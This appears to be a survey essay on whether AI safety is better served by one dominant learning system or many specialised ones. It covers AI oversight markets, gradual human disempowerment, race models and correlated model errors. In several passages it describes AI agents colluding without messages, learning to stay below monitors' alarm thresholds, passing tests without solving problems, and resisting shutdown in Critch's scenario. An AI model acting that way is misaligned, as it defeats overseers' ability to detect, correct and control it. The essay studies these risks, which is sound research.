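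Drexler's argument concerns question-answering systems in a deliberately designed arrangement. Firms in a market may not meet his conditions. Specialised learners would have different aims and experience, which helps, but each would know its own field far better than any other system. A chip designer's AI could not tell whether a litigation AI was giving subtly bad advice, and a weaker legal AI might miss it too. Rival general learners would be better placed to check each other. The problem is smaller where checking work is much easier than doing it. In formal mathematics, for example, a simple program can verify a proof that took great skill to find.

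Firms also need a reason to report what they find. A firm gains by exposing a competitor's faults but may lose by exposing those of a supplier or a large customer, and specialists in different fields would often be each other's suppliers and customers. They would deal with each other repeatedly, and continual learning would let their systems remember how the others had responded. Drexler expected collusion to be easier under these conditions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, just by observing the market. Systems could therefore collude without anyone instructing them to, and without exchanging messages that an investigator could find.

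Someone has to be able to act on a warning. If a critic finds a serious fault in a hospital's system, the hospital must be able to switch the system off and still treat patients.

A firm with a dominant learner could build its own critics by freezing several versions of the learner, training them to find faults in the main system and giving them comparable abilities. That could help the firm control its AI, but it would do less to protect the public from the firm, because the firm would choose the critics, read their reports and decide whether to publish them.

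### General ability from a network of specialists

Systems that work together could become more general than any one of them alone, a possibility Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One plans the work and later combines the results, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. A network of agents with enough different skills and a standard way to find and hire one another might be able to do any job a person can, even though no developer had built a general AI.

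They expect the economy to develop this way because the most capable general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and software that assigns the work. General ability might build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing tasks among agents. In either case, there might be no clear moment when it arrived. People could also be part of the network, doing physical or highly specialised jobs while the AI agents set the objectives.

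The financial report illustrates a division of labour that ordinary companies already have. It doesn't show that a network would develop its own goals or resist correction, and Tomašev and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis, without an experiment. But their point about testing doesn't depend on the network having goals. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis, describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. All four agents in the example could pass their own tests and still produce a wrong report because one treated another's guess as a fact. Since no firm would own the whole network, it would also be unclear who should pay to test it.

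Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, the first of which is the market's own rules. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment with controlled connections to the outside world. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions. Before taking on risky work, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic brakes would slow or stop trading if activity surged.

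The next layer sets conditions for entry. For example, an agent would have to resist manipulation and stop when an authorised person told it to. The third layer is monitoring, in which overseers would look for groups of agents that had formed a stable, closely connected core, and for sudden jumps in what groups could do together. They would keep some alarm thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. The outermost layer is law, insurance and international agreements, with limits on how much power or computing any group of agents could accumulate.

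The first difficulty is getting agents into the sandbox. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, observes that a completely open sandbox would in practice be the same as AI agents joining the existing economy. Agents would do that by default, so someone would have to build an enclosed market and persuade firms to use it. An agent is valuable because it can affect the real world, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every connection to the world could also let harm out. Requiring human approval for important actions might fail because there would be too many requests. Safety checks would also make careful agents slower and more expensive, so careless ones would win customers unless buyers paid extra for certified safety.

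Continual learning would weaken some of these protections. Under the proposal, an agent registers for a role, such as data analyst, and gets matching permissions. If it keeps learning, it could develop abilities beyond that role before its next certification. If one firm owned fifty agents and pooled their learning, knowledge would also pass between them through model updates, outside the market, and an investigator reading the message log would not see it.

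Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single general AI, because regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one. This is plausible if some authority runs the market well. But an authority able to identify, tax and halt every agent would have great power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network itself, could capture the authority and use its safeguards to do harm.

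### How people could lose influence while every system obeys

Those safeguards mostly address systems that misbehave, but people could also lose control through ordinary competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told several stories in which humanity dies out, though no single person, company or machine causes it.

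In the main story, rival technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies prefer to deal with each other, because they can agree terms faster. Those in mining, construction and utilities form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them produces an engineering version of the software, which improves the management version. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

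The companies then make deals too fast for banks to handle, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they once audited. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so courts that judge monopolies by harm to consumers find nothing wrong. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humans' long-term interests, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

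Critch stresses that the order of events hardly matters. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate and keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow quickly, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever people or systems carry out each step. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant still arrives if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting one company's AI would therefore not be enough, and Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (username tkgilbert), who contributed to the concept, advises looking at the structure of the whole market, including whether it has monopolies, unions and effective regulation.

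One objection to Critch's story is that it's hard to see why an automated, efficient company whose AI really served its shareholders would destroy the air they breathe. The story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque results of training, so it assumes that the AI is at least partly misaligned with its owners. But even if each owner got what they asked for, they could all suffer, because each would keep the profit from their own factory and bear only a small share of its pollution. Governments exist partly to solve such problems, so much depends on whether they would remain able and willing to do so.

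*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might not keep control among many specialised systems. People deliberately influence economies, cultures and states, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the paper argues that all three serve people mainly because they can't function without them, and that AI could end this dependence.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and AI systems make more of the decisions about what to produce. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change. The loss could be hard to notice at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of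 automation and then collapse before it is complete.

Ideas have similarly depended on people to survive, which has limited the harm they can do. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human followers.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would make coups easier, but in this account elections could continue without anyone seizing power, while the government had less and less reason to care about the voters.

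The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that protect it. Some remedies could make things worse. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they keep an income, but the government no longer needs their taxes and can threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that all this could happen even if every AI system correctly followed the goals its owner gave it.

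*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AI could do most jobs, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Ownership might also protect some people, since shareholders would still receive profits. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this protection would last. Their case rests on historical comparisons, such as one with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. They propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, which would give early evidence of whether the process had begun.

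*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that arises among many agents. But most of the steps leading to it would also occur with one dominant firm, because its customers would still compete with each other, and so would the countries where they work.

| Step | Many specialised learners | One dominant learner |
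|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most paid work | Field by field | Possibly in every field at once |
| Businesses remove human approval to keep up | Yes | Yes, because the firm's customers still compete |
| Auditors lose track of what automated businesses do | Deals are too fast to follow | More activity takes place inside one firm |
| Governments come to depend on AI profits | They can tax several firms | They depend mainly on one |
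| Countries loosen their rules to attract business | Yes | Yes, to win the firm's investment |
| One company can slow the process by itself | No, because customers go elsewhere | Yes, if its owners are willing |

The last row gives the main argument for a dominant firm. The firm could slow automated trading or keep people in important jobs, just as it could delay a release for testing, and a government would need to instruct only one company. But the firm would profit from the process, and the government might depend on it. Critch thought a single power could also cover the Earth with self-multiplying factories, but that rivalry made this more likely because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

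Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such measures to delay the process at best. The more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also suggest giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests and keep pace with other AIs.

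Sutskever described to Patel how AI delegates could fail even if they were loyal. Everyone might have an AI that earns money for them, argues for them in politics and sends them a short report, which they read before telling the AI to carry on. He said such a person is "no longer a participant" and called this a precarious position. After years of approving reports, people might be unable to recognise a bad decision, or to take over if they did. His solution, which he said he didn't like, was to connect people's brains to their AIs so that people would understand whatever their AIs understood.

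The structure of the market would also affect AI delegates. A firm with a dominant learner would probably supply the delegates on both sides of every negotiation. With many specialised learners, a person might have separate delegates for law, medicine and money. Their advice would sometimes conflict, and the person would probably ask another AI to decide between them.

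## Formal models of competition and safety

One argument for a single developer is that it would not have to race. Economists and philosophers have examined this argument with mathematical models. They specify what each developer wants and can choose, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The results follow from the assumptions, and how far they apply to real companies depends on how well the assumptions fit. Most of the models describe a race for one general AI, which only partly matches the situation specialised learners would face.

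### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

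Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest case, teams don't know their own capabilities or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. However, if there are n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

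s = µ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose µ and e are both 1. With two teams, each chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and the chance is 80 percent, even though the technology is equally dangerous. A team with four rivals takes more risk because it probably won't win, so it has less to lose from the extra danger.

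Disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they are. With the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's.

Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 10 and e still at 1, the formulas give a risk of about 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. The claim that extra teams add danger is therefore proved under two of the model's three assumptions about information, but it can fail under the third.

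In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only disadvantage of caution is falling behind in the race. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence that a real monopolist would be careful. Researchers have begun to test in the laboratory whether people behave like these teams, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

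### Fixed resources and the number of firms

Safety work takes staff and computing that a firm could use to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes the firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

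If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

The number of firms also determines whether achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, allowing for the risk of doom. The expected value is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it, yet firms keep racing even when it is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the model's three authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

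Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the same cutoff, and raises it when the number is above. A likely explanation is that firms which expect to gain from AGI want it to go well and spend part of the extra resources on safety, whereas firms that race only because others do have less reason to. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among many firms safer and a race among two or three more dangerous.

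Consolidation helps most clearly when firms merge and the industry's total resources stay the same. A larger share of those resources then goes to safety, and the risk of doom falls. If the merged firms also attract new investment, the new money should reduce the risk further when few firms remain, but could undo part of the benefit when many do. This claim about new investment is an inference from the model's separate results on the number of firms and on their resources, but it fits Dziuda's advice to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Having fewer firms also delays any benefits from AGI, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

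The model therefore gives some support to Belfield's proposed joint project, but none to letting several firms race until one has a dominant learner.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Competing labs have two reasons to go too fast. Each wants the commercial prize for being ahead, and each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each reason matters.

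Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 percent and steadily adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A lab that goes slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it is also exposed to that stage's dangers for longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

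A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount required a hurdle. For N racing labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting for its money. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint value. Under that rule, some lab wins the prize however fast they all go, so the labs together gain nothing extra from speed, and the hurdle is just r.

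Gan's main scenario has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing hurdle, the unshared danger for 0.5 and discounting for 0.25.

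| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Months to complete the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

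The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the labs still finish in 69 months because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins the prize, would lower it by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest accounts for 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates is more easily tempted by the prize. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

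Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore assumes the 18 months and derives the 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks to 21 points, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of it on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed race. Gan proved the formula for the hurdle, but the months and percentages are specific to one scenario.

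Gan also proved that if the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, each added lab raises the hurdle for all of them. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

With only one lab, there is no contest, the lab takes into account all the danger to the industry, and the hurdle falls to r. A sole developer would therefore take 69 months, as under the common rule. This is an inference, since Gan states the racing result for two or more labs, but it is the best support from any of these models for the idea that a single developer would be safer.

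If only one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, because competitors in their model respond to a convincing one by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what the labs would be worth anyway, rivals may even speed up slightly when one lab slows a little.

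In Gan's model, raising safety spending alone also has a limited effect, because labs use some of the added safety to race faster. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race in this model.

Under complete openness, every lab would publish its capability findings at once, so none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them equally. Gan proved that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. For continual learners, this openness would mean pooling what they learn across rival firms. Specialised firms would be very reluctant to do that because unshared experience protects their niches.

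### Whether two firms would stop in time

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it, but real firms watch their rivals and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends only on the more advanced firm, and no new risk arises once both have stopped.

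A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in profit from going further exceeds the added chance of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

Fudenberg and Koh proved that two competing firms make the technology at least as advanced as a monopolist would, but no more advanced than a firm would if it kept wrongly assuming its rival was about to stop. These two limits coincide if a firm's percentage gain from its own progress does not depend on its rival's progress. The two firms then stop exactly where a monopolist would, so competition adds no danger.

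The firms will stop in time only if each learns quickly that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. But faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself.

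With continual learning, rivals would probably take longer to find out whether a firm had stopped improving its AI. They can see that the firm has released no new model, but a continual learner becomes more capable through ordinary work, without a new release. A firm that claimed to have stopped would have to prove that no copy of its AI was still learning.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause development and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed, and disaster threatens only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If getting ahead is only slightly dangerous, both firms race. If it is very dangerous, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, so two identical industries could behave differently depending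 on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The danger has to be considerable before firms prefer restraint, because they count only their own lost profits. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year when they race together, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, racing is more profitable for both until the risk of disaster reaches 2 percent a year. At a constant 1 percent a year, both would rather race, even though the chance of disaster within 50 years would be about 40 percent. Being able to make an agreement would not help in that case, because neither firm would want one.

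Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that even an enormous danger may not deter two players from racing to deploy AGI when the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. In simplified form, let V be the prize, p the chance of catastrophe and D the harm it would do to each player. Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD, and letting the rival deploy is worth −pD. The difference is (1 − p)V, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision.

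These conclusions conflict because the models make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy regardless, so waiting does not prevent deployment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival sees the pause and has its own reasons to pause. Real firms would resemble Tan's players more closely if they worked in secret or believed that the winner would take everything. Those conditions fit a race to build a dominant learner better than a race for one of many niches.

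Tan proved that two measures would stop the players from deploying when the expected value is negative. One makes whoever causes the damage liable for both players' losses, and the other gives the loser a large enough share of the prize.

### Many niches in place of one prize

In nearly all these models, competitors pursue a single prize, whereas specialised learners would compete for many prizes and might keep the ones they won for years. None of the race models describes that situation directly, so the claims about niches below are inferences.

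Specialisation could give firms less reason to race because a rival's success would matter less to them. A firm that has mastered litigation loses little when another masters chip design. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to a low e. With five teams, µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.2 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 percent to zero. Tan's result also suggests that specialisation would help. If a firm that loses the race for one field can still win another, the second field works like a share of the prize, without any agreement to divide it. Specialists in unrelated fields may also come close to the case in *Racing to Ruin* where two firms go no further than a single firm would, since another firm's progress would hardly affect their profits.

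However, secure niches would not make firms take account of the danger to everyone else. In Gan's formula, a firm with no rival in its field has no contest term, but its hurdle is still Nr, which rises with the number of firms. The hurdle is only 0.75 percent a month with three firms, but 12.5 percent with fifty, well above the hurdle for three labs racing for a prize. Each of the fifty firms would count only a fiftieth of the danger it added, and would go at full speed even without a rival. Only firms whose systems could cause a catastrophe count towards N. A litigation system probably couldn't cause one by itself, but a system that designs viruses might.

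While the niches are still unoccupied, labs race harder to enter them first because entering later will be difficult. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models how feedback between use and data lets an early lead grow. In that model, if the feedback is strong enough, a market with several competitors ends up with a single winner. In Gan's model, a more valuable head start means a higher κ. Doubling κ leads three labs to put 95 percent of their computing into research and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, while halving it reduces the research share to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent.

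A specialised firm may also have more at stake in its race than a general one. A start-up with a single product is worth very little if it loses, while a large developer that loses one field still has the others. The start-up therefore has a higher π, and raising π from 0.5 to 0.75 is enough to move Gan's labs to 95 percent.

A market of specialists would therefore be most dangerous while its niches were still open. The pressure to cut corners on safety should ease as firms become established, unless new fields keep opening or learners become general enough to enter any field. With a dominant learner, there would be a single race for the whole economy, with a much larger prize, and it would end once one learner had won. A firm that cut corners to win one field could probably do less harm with its system than a firm that did so to win the whole economy.

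The race models leave out the ways fields depend on one another. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing from their assigned work to a task of their own. For example, an agent might pass a performance test without solving the problem. In the model, the more computing agents divert, the higher the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy.

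In an economy with one sector, Pinter found that firms may install too much AI because they ignore the risk they add for others. With two sectors, firms may install too little in one. In Pinter's example, final production needs both software and consumer devices. Adding AI to the device sector increases the supply of devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Because the agents in the software sector care partly about profit, the higher price leads them to do more useful work, and total diversion falls. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. The right limit on AI in one sector may therefore depend on what neighbouring sectors produce, and a regulator that applied the same charge everywhere could make some sectors worse.

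### What a secure monopolist would spend on safety

A monopolist that no longer feared rivals would have no contest to win, and it would have more to lose from a catastrophe than any one firm in a competitive industry, because it would own the whole industry's value. But it would still have no commercial reason to consider other people's losses.

Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe would destroy it, and each $1 billion it spends on safety removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The firm will keep spending until the risk is down to 1 percent, because below that another $1 billion would save it less than $1 billion in expected losses. If the catastrophe would also cost outsiders $9 trillion, someone who counted all the losses would continue until the risk was 0.1 percent. Starting from a risk of 10 percent, the firm would spend about $22 billion, half of what the full losses would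 justify.

Five firms worth $200 billion each would be less safe than a monopolist, even if they weren't racing. Each would stop spending when the risk from its own system was 5 percent. If the five risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A monopolist spends too little on preventing shared catastrophes, and separate firms spend even less on each system because each counts a smaller loss.

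In *Racing to Ruin*, if another year of development would permanently raise a monopolist's profits by 5 percent, it continues as long as that year adds less than about a 5 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh proved that competitors never stop sooner than the monopolist, but people who get none of the profit have no reason to accept even the monopolist's level of risk. Gan's common rule has a similar limitation, because it maximises the labs' own value and ignores losses to everyone else.

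A monopolist has even less reason to prevent harms that fall only on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI to make sexual images of someone without their consent. This harms the victim but doesn't cost the developer money.

A firm may still prevent such harms to protect its reputation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that this could give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies. It also cited theory and evidence from other industries that firms in highly competitive markets under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, additional sales cost little and each product becomes more useful as more people use it. The market for general AI models meets those conditions, but direct studies of it were lacking when the report appeared. A bad reputation hurts a firm mainly when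 its customers can leave. A dominant learner's customers would have no equally good alternative, so the firm could keep their business even after losing their trust.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. Unsafe AI is expensive for those firms, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among the firms generally increases investment in safety, whereas a race among developers tends to reduce it. A monopolist that supplied a base model to many competing specialists might therefore spend more on safety than one whose customers faced little competition. This incentive applies only to harms that cost the customers money. It would give the provider a reason to fix a defect that made an accounting system lose clients' records, but not to prevent a slow loss of public influence over the economy.

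Pinter examined what a dominant learner would do if it directed work in many firms. In the model, a single controller allocates AI capacity across the firms and takes its effect on the whole economy into account. Diverting more capacity lowers the wages its firms pay, which gives the controller a reason to divert more, but it also exposes all those firms to a common loss, which gives it a reason to divert less. Either effect can be larger, so putting more firms under one controller may increase or reduce the diversion. Pinter's result therefore gives no general reason to expect a single AI to behave better than many separate ones.

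Liability could make a monopolist count the harm to outsiders. In the example of the $1 trillion firm, making it pay the full $9 trillion would raise its safety spending to the right level if it could pay. But the firm is worth only $1 trillion, and the catastrophe would destroy that too. Tan argues that liability can deter a developer in advance even when the worst outcome is existential, because the same failures also cause lesser disasters, which courts can punish. This works only if courts can still enforce a judgment against the firm and the government can manage without the firm's system while they do.

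## Measurements of whether different models fail together

Suppose ten fields, such as medicine, banking and electricity supply, each depend on an AI system, and each field has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If one system serves all ten and any fault stops it everywhere, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 percent. With ten independent systems, that chance is negligible (0.01¹⁰). But the chance that at least one field fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the single system. The expected number of failed fields is 0.1 either way.

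Which arrangement is safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, for example because a system has helped someone make a dangerous virus, the single system is safer. If the other fields can manage without the failed one until engineers repair it, ten systems are safer, even if two failures would be enough for a disaster. The chance that two or more of the ten fail is about 0.4 percent, and for three or more it is about 0.01 percent.

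The example assumes that a dominant learner would fail in every field at once, but it might misread tax law and still run a power grid well. The example also assumes that ten separate systems fail independently. Researchers have tested existing models and found that their failures are not independent when they do the same task.

### Monoculture

Monoculture means that many users or firms rely on the same or nearly the same model. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with a single variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

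In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the list. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it might catch a mistake in the first ranking.

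Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm good enough that each of two firms will choose it whatever the other does, but not good enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Both firms then hire worse people on average than if they had kept their own evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that the loss is limited in a similar market, where firms' selfish choices give them at least half of the best total value they could have achieved, however many firms there are.

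Raghavan later defended monoculture against the common complaint that if all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This argument does not carry over to safety, because the number of hospitals or banks that fail in a year is not fixed.

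Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can bring more information to a decision. But they point out that one system could average the scores of many algorithms, which would work at least as well as keeping the algorithms in separate firms, though they are unsure whether this is practical. A firm with a dominant learner could therefore regain some diversity by training several models separately and combining their answers. This might improve its decisions, but the firm would still control all the models and could withdraw them all at once.

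### The effective number of systems

If several systems tend to make the same mistakes, they give less protection than their number suggests. The effective number of systems is how many fully independent systems would give the same protection. For N systems whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The correlation is 0 if the systems err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from averaging the systems' estimates of a quantity. Averaging N estimates divides the variance of the error by N if the errors are independent, but only by the smaller number that the formula gives if they are correlated.

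With a correlation of r = 0.68, ten systems count as 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent systems. Adding more systems barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.47.

Correlation also changes the example of the ten fields. Suppose that with probability r the ten systems either all fail or all work, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each field still has a 1 percent chance of failure.

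| Correlation between systems | Effective number | All ten fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Negligible | 9.6% |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 0.40% | 6.1% |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.68% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

A moderate correlation between failures is enough to turn a negligible chance of total failure into a real one. At a correlation of 0.40, ten systems are only two and a half times less likely than a single system to fail everywhere, and still six times more likely to fail somewhere.

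The average correlation can also be misleading. If five of the fields share one model and the other five share a second, independent model, the average correlation between fields is 0.44, but all ten fail only if both models do, which has a 0.01 percent chance. If the same average correlation came from one fault common to all ten, as in the table, the chance would be more than forty times higher. A regulator would therefore need to know which systems share a weakness as well as how correlated they are on average.

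### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest survey of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues used 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

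When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture, but a shared developer did not explain most of the agreement. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

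Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would often fall for the same trick question. The 60 percent figure also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which matters more if one is supposed to take over when the other fails.

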